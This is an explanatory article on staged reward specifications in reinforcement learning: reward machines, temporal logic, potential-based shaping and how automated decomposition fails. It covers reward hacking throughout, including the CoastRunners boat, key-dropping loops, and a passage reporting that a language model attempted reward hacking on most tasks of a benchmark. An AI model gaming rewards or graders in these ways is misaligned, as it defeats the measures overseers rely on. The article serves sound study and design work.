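# Specifying tasks as ordered subgoals, and how automated decomposition fails

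## Tasks written as ordered stages, and where reward hacking can enter

A staged task specification describes a job to a learning agent as a sequence of conditions, called stages or subgoals, and rewards the agent each time it brings one about. For example, the stages might be to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Dividing a task into stages is called decomposition. The alternative is to give a single score at the end, but an agent that learns by trial and error may never reach the end of a long task, and so may never receive that score. Rewards for each stage let the agent start learning earlier, but they also give the designer more to get wrong.

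### Reinforcement learning and the problem of history

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent finds itself in a state *s*, which is a description of the current situation, and picks an action *a*. The environment answers with a new state *s′* and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

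G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that reward depends only on the current state, the action, and the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markovian. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door again. The reward is due at the end of the sequence, when the closed freezer looks much the same as it did at the start.

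*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a 12-by-9 grid called OfficeWorld, where the state is only the agent's position. The agent should earn a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. From square (4, 6), it can step left to the coffee machine, step back, and walk two squares down to the office at (4, 4), which earns 1. If it skips the coffee machine and walks straight down, it reaches the office by the same last move but should earn 0. A reward function that depends only on position and action can't be correct in both cases.

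The key-door-goal task, a standard test in the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, has the same structure. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and get to a green square. It is rewarded only for reaching that square, and the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), or 0 if time runs out. If the state held only the agent's position, this task would be as ambiguous as the coffee run. MiniGrid's full state also includes what the agent is carrying and whether the door is open, closed or locked, so it records some of the history. For instance, the door starts out locked, so a door that is closed but unlocked shows that the agent has opened it before. But an agent that picks up the key and puts it back where it was leaves the room as it found it, so if someone adds a reward for picking up the key, the state won't show that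 the agent has already collected it.

### Reward machines

A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine that reads events, keeps track of the stage the agent has reached, and pays reward as it moves from one stage to the next. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set P of propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the environment such as "the agent holds the key". Their simple reward machine over P then has five parts:

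- U, a finite set of machine states
- u₀, the initial state, a member of U
- F, a set of terminal states, in which the task is over
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F, the transition function
- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ, the reward function

The symbol 2ᴾ stands for the set of all subsets of P. At every step the machine receives one of these subsets, called the label, which contains the propositions true at that moment. Definitions vary a little between papers. Parac and colleagues, for instance, specify one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for unrecoverable failure.

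*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) includes a machine for Door Key written by a language model. In shortened form, its propositions are *key* (the agent is carrying a key), *door* (a door is open) and *goal* (the agent is on the goal square).

| Machine state | Meaning | Condition | Next state | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | no key in hand | *key* is true | u₁ | 0.2 |
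| u₁ | key in hand, door still shut | *door* is true | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | key in hand, door still shut | *key* is false | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | door opened | *goal* is true | u₃ | 1.0 |
| u₃ | finished | none | u₃ | 0 |

On any other label the machine stays where it is and pays nothing.

Suppose the agent, an empty square, the key, the door and the goal lie in that order along one corridor. A successful run then takes six actions.

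| Step | Action | True propositions | Machine state | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move forward | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | pick up | *key* | u₀ → u₁ | 0.2 |
| 3 | move forward | *key* | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | toggle the door | *key*, *door* | u₁ → u₂ | 0.3 |
| 5 | move forward | *key*, *door* | u₂ → u₂ | 0 |
| 6 | move forward | *key*, *door*, *goal* | u₂ → u₃ | 1.0 |

The payments add up to 1.5, or about 0.99 after discounting at γ = 0.9.

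Suppose another agent begins the same way, so that after its second action it holds the key and has earned 0.2. It then drops the key, so *key* becomes false, the machine returns to u₀ and the agent loses 0.2. It picks the key up again, earning another 0.2, then steps forward and opens the door, earning 0.3. It spends the remaining time closing and reopening the door. The machine stays in u₂ while it does this, because *goal* never becomes true.

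This agent has collected 0.5 from the machine and 0 from the environment. The machine's reward is the specified reward, which the stage specification and its propositions produce for training. The environment's reward can serve as a true-task measure, a separate check on whether the agent did the job, provided that nobody trains on it. Creus Castanver and colleagues do train on the sum of both rewards. The gap between them does not make the machine a bad one, because finishing still yields three times as much reward as stalling, so a well-trained agent should finish.

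In the failed run, the machine's memory limits what the agent can gain by repeating a subgoal. Dropping the key subtracts exactly the reward that picking it up added. Discounting still leaves a small gain, 0.018 for a pick-up at step two and a drop at step three. Potential-based shaping, where each bonus is the discounted change in a score assigned to states, removes even that gain and leaves the best policy unchanged. The door shows the role of memory more clearly. Once the machine has left u₁, reopening the door earns nothing. A rule with no memory that gave 0.3 each time the door went from shut to open would give 3.0 for ten openings, twice what the agent gets for completing the task. In Door Key, such a rule could be fixed without memory by rewarding the agent only when a locked door opens, but that fix wouldn't work for a door with no lock.

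For any of this to help with learning, the agent has to know which stage the machine is in. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore treat the pair ⟨s, u⟩, environment state plus machine state, as the state of a larger decision process:

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Here p is the environment's transition probability and L(s, a, s′) is the label for the step. The environment's dynamics are unchanged, and the machine's state updates deterministically. In the office grid, arriving at (4, 4) gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in its "has coffee" state and 0 if it is in its "no coffee" state. The reward now depends only on the current pair of environment and machine states, so it is Markovian, and any standard learning algorithm applies with its usual guarantees.

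A reward machine's memory is finite, so it cannot keep an open-ended count of how often the agent has visited a place. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) illustrates another limit with a mining task in which the same last step earns a reward of 1 if the agent collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum. An ordinary reward machine can output those two fixed rewards but cannot represent rewards that vary at random around them.

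### The labelling function

A reward machine receives information about the environment only through labels. The labelling function, L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ, takes the previous state, the action and the new state and returns the set of propositions that hold. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) compares a specification without a labelling function to a boss who asks an employee to get the "dax" and throw away the "blick". Even tasks that don't depend on history need this function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) observes that a reward machine cannot express a reward for reaching one particular state unless the labelling function emits an event for that state.

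In a simulator, the labelling function is usually a few lines of code with access to the simulator's internals. In *ARM-FM*, the code for *key* checks the type of the object the agent is carrying, and the code for *goal* checks the object on the agent's square. The code for *door* scans the whole grid and returns true if it finds any open door. All three tests read the full current state, and they are exact on a map with a single door. If the map had a second door that started open, the same code would credit the agent with the door stage one step after it picked up the key.

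Outside simulators, a sensor or a trained model has to determine which propositions hold. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to do this from images of the environment. An error can put the machine in the wrong state, and the agent then learns what to do after a stage it has not completed.

### The same task in temporal logic

Drawing a machine by hand is easy for four states and tedious for forty. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences in time, offers a more compact notation. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow such specifications, uses the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) together with three temporal operators:

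- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

The key-door-goal task becomes

F (key ∧ F (door ∧ F goal)).

At some point the agent has the key, from that point on the door is at some time open, and from there the agent at some time stands on the goal. This formula asks for an order but forbids nothing. If the wall had a gap in it, an agent could visit the goal first, go back for the key and the door, return to the goal, and satisfy the formula. A designer who objects to early visits can write

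(¬door U key) ∧ (¬goal U door) ∧ F goal

instead, which keeps the door shut until the agent has the key and keeps the agent off the goal until the door is open. A room with lava in it might call for an extra G ¬lava. Either formula is a fair rendering of "key, then door, then goal", and they disagree about which trajectories count, so somebody has to choose.

Software converts a formula into an automaton by tracking what the rest of the trajectory must still satisfy. At the start, that is the whole formula. After a step on which *key* is true, it is F (door ∧ F goal). After *door*, it is F goal, and after *goal*, nothing remains and the automaton accepts. These four remainders are the automaton's states. They correspond to u₀ to u₃ above, except that the automaton has no transition back if the agent drops the key. Because "eventually" includes the present moment, a label with *key* and *door*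 both true also advances the automaton two states at once, whereas the reward machine advances one state per step.

Camacho and colleagues describe the last part of the translation, in which the designer attaches a number r to a formula and the resulting reward machine gives a reward of r on each step that lands the automaton in an accepting state. Given several formulas, the machine runs their automata in parallel and adds up the rewards, so automata with m₁, m₂, … states can require as many as m₁ × m₂ × … machine states. Building each automaton can take time double-exponential in the length of its formula, though the available tools work well in practice.

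This rule can reward the agent repeatedly for the same achievement. An automaton for an "eventually" formula stays in its accepting state once it gets there, so the agent would receive the reward again at every later step if the episode continued. In the office grid, Camacho and colleagues added a clause to the coffee formula solely to stop the agent from collecting a second reward for being in the office.

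The agent then trains on pairs of environment state and automaton state, as with reward machines. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) and *Do It for HER* (2026) both set up the problem this way. LTL originally describes infinite sequences, but every training run ends, and this mismatch limits what learning can guarantee. *Do It for HER* uses a variant of LTL for finite sequences.

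### Who writes the stages

A person can write a reward machine directly. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses one for a key-and-door task that has three states (before getting the key, holding the key, door opened) and is simple enough to sketch on paper. A person can also write a formula and have a compiler generate the machine from it.

An automated planner needs a symbolic description of each action, covering what must be true before the agent can take it and what will be true afterwards. The planner uses these descriptions to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the effect of each action can serve as a stage. Errors in the descriptions carry over to the stages. For example, if the description of unlocking the door omits the need for the key, the planner will leave out the stage of getting the key.

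Other algorithms infer the stages from experience. The method of Parac and colleagues sorts recorded label sequences into those that reached the goal, those that hit a dead end and those that did neither. It then searches for a machine that ends in the accepting state for the first group, the rejecting state for the second and some other state for the third. The search trades the length of the machine's description against penalties for the sequences it misclassifies. When the agent produces a sequence that the current machine probably misclassifies, the method learns a new machine. Such an algorithm finds a pattern in labels and outcomes, but somebody still has to provide the labels. Parac and Ardon note that several methods of this kind take a labelling function as given.

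For most of the tasks in *ARM-FM*, OpenAI's GPT-4o used a description and a picture of the environment to write the reward machine, the labelling code and a plain-language instruction for each stage. A second model criticised the draft over several rounds, and a person could step in. The critic's instructions for Door Key include checking that the sizes of the rewards do not allow reward hacking.

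### Reward hacking and the CoastRunners boat

Reward hacking means obtaining high specified reward through behaviour that does poorly on the intended task. Rogero (2026), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces it to the use of proxies, since training rewards whatever scores well on a measure that only partly tracks what people wanted. The pattern is older than machine learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which formally defines the idea, mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

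The best-known case of reward hacking in reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. That figure measures the specified reward. The evidence on the intended task is the researchers' description of what the boat did,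 which is enough for a failure this plain.

The targets were effectively stages, since they marked out a route and hitting them in order would have taken the boat around the course. But the score didn't track which targets the boat had already hit, so the lagoon had much the same flaw as the door that gives a reward of 0.3 every time it opens. A reward machine that rewarded each target once, in course order, would have removed the incentive to hit the same targets repeatedly. Its designers would also have had to make some new decisions, such as whether a boat that misses one target but wins the race should get any reward for the rest of the course.

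Reward hacking has since spread well beyond games. Rogero says the early agents found their exploits more or less by accident, and contrasts them with language models that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. The report cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

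### Four places where a stage specification can be wrong

Writing the task as stages can remove one exploit and leave or create others. The errors can sit in four places.

1. *Which stages the specification lists, and in what order.* A stage or a transition can be missing. The first machine that the language model in *ARM-FM* wrote for a task called UnlockPickup overlooked an agent that drops the key after picking it up, and a person had to point this out. The specification can also demand too much. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a machine for delivering coffee and mail that lets the agent fetch either one first, whichever is closer. A machine that insisted on coffee first would withhold credit from perfectly good deliveries. That makes it an over-rigid specification, one that rejects or underpays good ways of doing the task because it fixes an order, a route or a time that the task does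 not require.

2. *When the stages must happen.* An ordinary reward machine tracks order and has no clock. Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *About Time*, point out that it therefore cannot express an instruction such as slowing a car for three seconds while a pedestrian crosses. They add clocks to the machine, and in their taxi example the passenger pick-up has to happen before a clock passes 14. Leave the deadline out, and a taxi that turns up far too late still completes the stage. Set it too tight, and the specification rejects good driving.

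3. *What each stage pays.* In the robot-arm tasks of *ARM-FM*, the model's first choice of payments led the agent to grasp the object and never move it to its destination. A person rescaled the payments and left the events as they were, since the stages themselves were sound.

4. *How the labelling function detects completion.* For another *ARM-FM* task, the code that decides whether the agent has entered the goal room checks whether it is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. On the intended map the two conditions may well coincide. On a map with the goal room anywhere else, the agent would collect the payment for standing in the wrong place.

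## Proofs about paying for completed stages

If the labelling function credits an agent for standing in the wrong part of the grid, the agent should learn to stand there. For environments small enough to list state by state, this follows from a convergence theorem. Toro Icarte and colleagues state it for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry for each combination of environment state *s*, machine state *u* and action *a*. The entry q(s, u, a) estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards

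r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where *r* is the reward just received and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available next. If the agent tries every action in every pair ⟨s, u⟩ infinitely often, the table converges to the true values, and picking the highest entry in each pair is an optimal policy. Watkins and Dayan proved this for ordinary decision processes in 1992. Since the pairs form an ordinary decision process, their proof carries over.

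Toro Icarte and colleagues prove the same result for a faster variant. The environment moves from *s* to *s′* in the same way whatever state the machine is in, so after each real step the algorithm can compute the reward that every machine state would have given and learn from all of them at once. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get to the office, which it will need later. The guarantee holds only when Q-learning stores its values in a table. With a neural network instead, Q-learning may not converge to an optimal policy, and Camacho and colleagues note that it can even diverge.

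"Optimal" here means optimal for the combined process, whose definition includes the labelling function and the machine's transitions and rewards. If the designer gets one of these wrong, the theorem still holds, but the agent converges to the best policy for the process as specified, not for the task the designer intended. The experiments have the same limit. In the office grid, the faster variant soon reached the best possible average reward on four tasks, but the machine itself defined that reward, so a faulty label would not have lowered the score.

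### Bonuses the agent can earn again

A well-known case of a bad intermediate reward predates reward machines by twenty years. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, which rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent failed the task and rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

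Klassen reduces the problem to a short line of states in which every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 on every round trip, and without discounting it can make enough round trips to collect more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

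The key-door-goal task has the same weakness. Let the discount factor be 0.99, and let the agent receive 1 for the key, 1 for the door and 10 for the goal. Finishing is then worth at most 12, and somewhat less after discounting. But suppose the agent gets the first bonus at every pick-up. It can pick the key up now, drop it on the next step, pick it up again on the step after that, and carry on forever:

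1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25

The best policy for this reward never opens the door, and Q-learning would converge to it. The loop yields a high return even with a time limit, since fourteen pick-ups take 27 steps and are already worth 12.3.

A reward machine that changes state after the first pick-up rewards the agent for the key only once, which removes the loop of dropping the key and picking it up again for more reward. A machine can also restore the loop by returning to an earlier state. The Door Key machine in *ARM-FM* returns to its first state after a drop, and without its deduction of 0.2 it would reward every pick-up, as a rule with no memory does.

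### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, and traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses of other kinds. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number. A step from *s* to *s′* then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

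F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state of higher potential generally adds reward, and moving back subtracts it. If the potential rises by 3 from each state to the next in Klassen's line, a forward move still gets an extra 3, but a backward move loses 3. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, the same as without bonuses.

Let Φ be 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't. Picking up the key earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and dropping it earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The drop comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.99 and the two rewards sum to 0. Each step spent holding the key earns 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. The table compares the loop with picking the key up once and keeping it forever, ignoring the door and the goal.

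| Payment for the key | Pick up and drop forever | Pick up once and hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every pick-up | 50.25 | 1 |
| 1 at the first pick-up only | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at a pick-up, −1 at a drop | 0.50 | 1 |
| potentials of 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cancellation is general. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Every potential in the middle of the run enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, which leaves

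shaped return = ordinary return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The bonuses around any closed loop therefore add up to zero without discounting, and to −(1 − γᴺ)Φ(s₀) with discounting, for a loop of N steps. The agent would collect the same discounted total by standing still in s₀ for N steps, so going round the loop brings no advantage over waiting.

Klassen's proof of the theorem takes the equation that defines the optimal values and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. The result is the same equation for the shaped reward, with optimal values

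Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

Within a state, every action's value falls by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates it, for any bonus without the potential form, there is some environment and reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. Only the potential form is therefore safe in every environment, though a designer who knows the environment may be able to show that another bonus is safe there.

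Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ added to its initial Q-table. Tabular Q-learning converges from any starting table, which is another reason the method is safe: Φ can speed up or slow down learning but not change its result. This also means that if the reward at the goal is wrong, Φ can't correct it, and good shaping only helps the agent learn the wrong behaviour sooner.

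Ng and colleagues already applied the method to stages. Klassen describes their grid in which the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, with a state that records the flags collected so far. The potential was

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) ÷ 5) × t,

where *n* is the number of subgoals accomplished and *t* is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of *t*, so it earns roughly that much, and the agent can't use the flags to make an endless income.

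The theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed during training. Grześ notes that learning with a changing potential is also possible under fairly mild conditions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats as an open question how the speed at which a shaping signal adapts relates to the learner's stability.

### The potential where an episode ends

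In the sum above, the agent can't control Φ(s₀), but γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent ends up. Grześ shows how this can make the agent prefer the wrong ending, using two terminal states reached directly from a state of potential 0. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with a reward of 0 for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

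The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. In the key example, an agent that still has the key when time runs out after 100 steps would otherwise keep a discounted reward of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for holding it. The usual potential still applies if another episode passes through the same state and continues.

### Potentials over machine states

Since a reward machine's state is part of the combined state, a designer can attach potentials to the stages. Camacho and colleagues do this automatically. Their method treats the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any transition. It then computes the best return v*(u) from each machine state and sets Φ(s, u) = −v*(u).

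Their example is the coffee delivery task, in which the agent must not step on the decorations in the building. The discount factor is 0.9, and the machine gives a reward of 1 for a delivery. The best return is 1.0 once the agent has the coffee and 0.9 one stage earlier, so the potentials are −1.0 and −0.9, with 0 for states in which the episode is over. With these potentials, a step that doesn't change the machine's state gives a reward of 0.09 before the agent has the coffee and 0.1 afterward, and a delivery gives 2 instead of 1.

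Breaking a decoration ends the episode in failure, yet it earns a reward of 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1.0 after. An agent that stood still forever without coffee would also earn 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Both outcomes were worth 0 before shaping, and the potentials raised them by the same amount, so shaping creates no preference between them. Delivering the coffee is still better than either. A lower potential for the failure state would reduce its reward, but Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

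Camacho and colleagues tested the method with 30 runs in each of three environments. It sped up learning in the two grid worlds and made no difference in a continuous one, where a neural network replaced the table. Toro Icarte and colleagues likewise found that it helped only in discrete environments. Both groups measured the machine's reward but did not measure task performance separately.

### Bonuses paid only once

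Paying for each stage once stops the loop, but it doesn't make the payments harmless. Suppose the wall in the key-door room has a gap, so that the agent can reach the goal in five steps without the key. The route through the door takes twenty steps, with the key at step 6 and the door at step 12. The machine pays 10 for the goal from any stage, plus 1 for the key and 1 for the door, each only once. With a reward at step *n* discounted by 0.99ⁿ, the two routes are worth

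short route: 10 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 9.51

long route: 0.99⁶ + 0.99¹² + 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.94 + 0.89 + 8.18 = 10.01.

If the designer only wanted the agent to reach the goal, the bonuses make it walk four times as far as necessary. Giving the three stages potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and the end a potential of 0, ranks the routes correctly again. The last step on the long route then earns 10 − 2 = 8, and the subtracted 2 cancels what the agent gained from the key and the door.

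| | Goal reward only | One-time bonuses | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, no key | 9.51 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Long route, key and door | 8.18 | 10.01 | 8.18 |

Smaller bonuses would also have worked on this map. If the bonuses for the key and the door were each below about 0.73, the agent would take the short route. But that threshold depends on the map, so a designer who doesn't know the routes in advance can't choose a safe size. If the way through the gap took nineteen steps instead of five, bonuses of 0.05 would be enough to send the agent through the door.

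The calculation also assumes that the key and the door have no value of their own. If the designer wants the agent to use the door, for example because the gap is unsafe, then the goal reward is incomplete and the one-time bonuses are part of the task. Potentials would be unsuitable in that case because they would leave the agent free to use the gap.

### When a reward counts as hackable

The two routes are ranked one way by the goal reward and the other way by the bonuses, and this kind of disagreement is the basis of a formal definition. It comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper that also appeared under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies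 π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. In the applications that matter, one function is the true reward and the other is the proxy the agent trains on. If the proxy were unhackable, increasing its return would never lower the true return.

Their main theorem is that such proxies hardly exist. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Over the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable are equivalent.

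The reason is that returns are linear in visit counts. If N(s, a) is the discounted number of times that a policy takes action *a* in state *s*, its return is the sum of R(s, a) × N(s, a) over all states and actions. Each policy is then a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward defines the direction in which the return rises fastest. Unless two rewards have the same direction, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other.

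The proof assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend on the current state and action. A reward machine in a finite environment meets these assumptions if its state is counted as part of the current state and the true reward can also be written as a function of this combined state and the action. The policy set must contain an open set, which is roughly a region where one can adjust the action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving it. Restricting the set to good policies doesn't avoid the result, because the policies whose proxy return is within any fixed ε > 0 of the best contain such a region, as do the nearly deterministic policies. *Defining and characterising reward hacking*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the policies close to a given base policy as another example.

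Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit counts, some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy is unhackable. The set of all deterministic policies is one such set. Their cleaning robot example shows that whether a given proxy is unhackable can depend on the true values. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, worth 1, the bedroom, worth 1.5, and the kitchen, worth 2. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the proxy still gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms are together worth only 2.5. Equal rewards for stages of unequal value can go wrong in the same way.

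Potential-based stage bonuses, with the right terminal condition, shift every policy's return by the same amount for a given start. The shaped reward therefore ranks policies the same way as the original, so adding the bonuses can't make the pair hackable. If stage bonuses change the ranking, the shaped reward is hackable with respect to the true reward, unless the true reward is trivial. Tracking which stages are complete can remove a particular exploit, such as the key loop, but the reward may still be hackable. Stage bonuses written by a language model are not guaranteed to be potential-based.

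How worrying this is depends on how often training would find the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The definition is symmetric, so a proxy also counts as hackable when it underrates some excellent policy that the agent would never find. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change.

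In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) propose a looser definition, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Assuming the correlation holds, the key loop counts as hacking against any reference that sometimes reaches the goal, because the loop's true return is 0. The detour has a true return of 8.18, so it counts only against a reference with a higher true return. This definition allows positive guarantees. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that a reward function repaired by its method is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

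### Solving each stage separately

All of these results concern an agent that maximises the return over the whole task. A designer can instead train a separate policy for each stage, but this can fail even when the stages, rewards and labels are all correct.

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards for such a system. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest return of any policy that respects the given division into subtasks. Recursive optimality is weaker and requires only that each subtask's policy be optimal for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich calls this a kind of local optimality.

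Suppose a room contains two keys that both fit the door. The first is three steps from the agent and twelve from the door, and the second is five steps from the agent and two from the door. A policy trained only to get a key as soon as possible takes the first one, and the agent reaches the door after fifteen steps. A policy trained on the whole task takes the second key and reaches the door in seven. Training a separate policy for each stage therefore makes the task take more than twice as long as necessary, even though each policy is optimal for its own stage.

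Dietterich accepts this loss because recursive optimality lets the agent solve a subtask without reference to its context. A policy for leaving a room can then serve in any task that involves leaving that room. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) illustrates the difference with a traveller, whose hierarchically optimal policy picks the exit that minimises total travelling time to the destination. In MAXQ the designer can recover this behaviour by passing the relevant facts, such as the destination, to the subtask as parameters, but the policy then has more cases to learn.

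The same trade-off appears in reward machines. One method from Toro Icarte and colleagues learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each lower-level policy gets a bonus for causing its transition. In the office grid, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station even when another would make the whole delivery shorter. This method often learns faster at first than the method that treats the task as a whole, but then settles on a worse policy.

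They also compared the two methods on a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, which had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the whole-task method averaged nine laps and the stage-by-stage method about six. The whole-task method learned to brake before each point so that it could turn quickly, while the stage-by-stage method ran at full speed until it arrived and overshot. The machine rewarded completed laps, which largely matches the intended task, so the lower score reflects worse performance on both the reward and the task.

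In a second task, the robot had to pass five points in a line and reach the last one as soon as possible. The stage-by-stage method did best, finishing in under 90 steps. The whole-task method finished in about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. Because the points were in a line, the robot had no turn to prepare for, so running to each point at full speed was close to the fastest way to reach the last.

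## Proofs about turning temporal logic into reward

A formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false of a complete run, and the natural goal is a policy that maximizes the probability that it is true. But a learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, so someone has to choose a reward whose best policy is also the best policy for the formula. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still calls this a "crucial obstacle". With a badly chosen reward, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when the formula expresses the task perfectly.

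### How discounting changes the goal

The simplest translation gives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts and then ends the episode. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula. With discounting, it also depends on how soon the agent succeeds.

Suppose the agent has two ways to get the key, open the door and reach the goal. One takes 50 steps and always works. The other takes 5 steps but crosses a bridge that collapses one time in ten, ending the run in failure. The last row of the table replaces the safe route with a longer one.

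| Route | Probability of success | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, weak bridge | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 steps, safe | 1 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 500 steps, safe | 1 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

At γ = 0.99 the agent learns to cross the bridge. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this for the 50-step route but not for the 500-step one. Some designers would accept a risk to save time, but the formula includes nothing about time. The discount factor determines how much reliability the agent gives up for speed, and often nobody has chosen that tradeoff.

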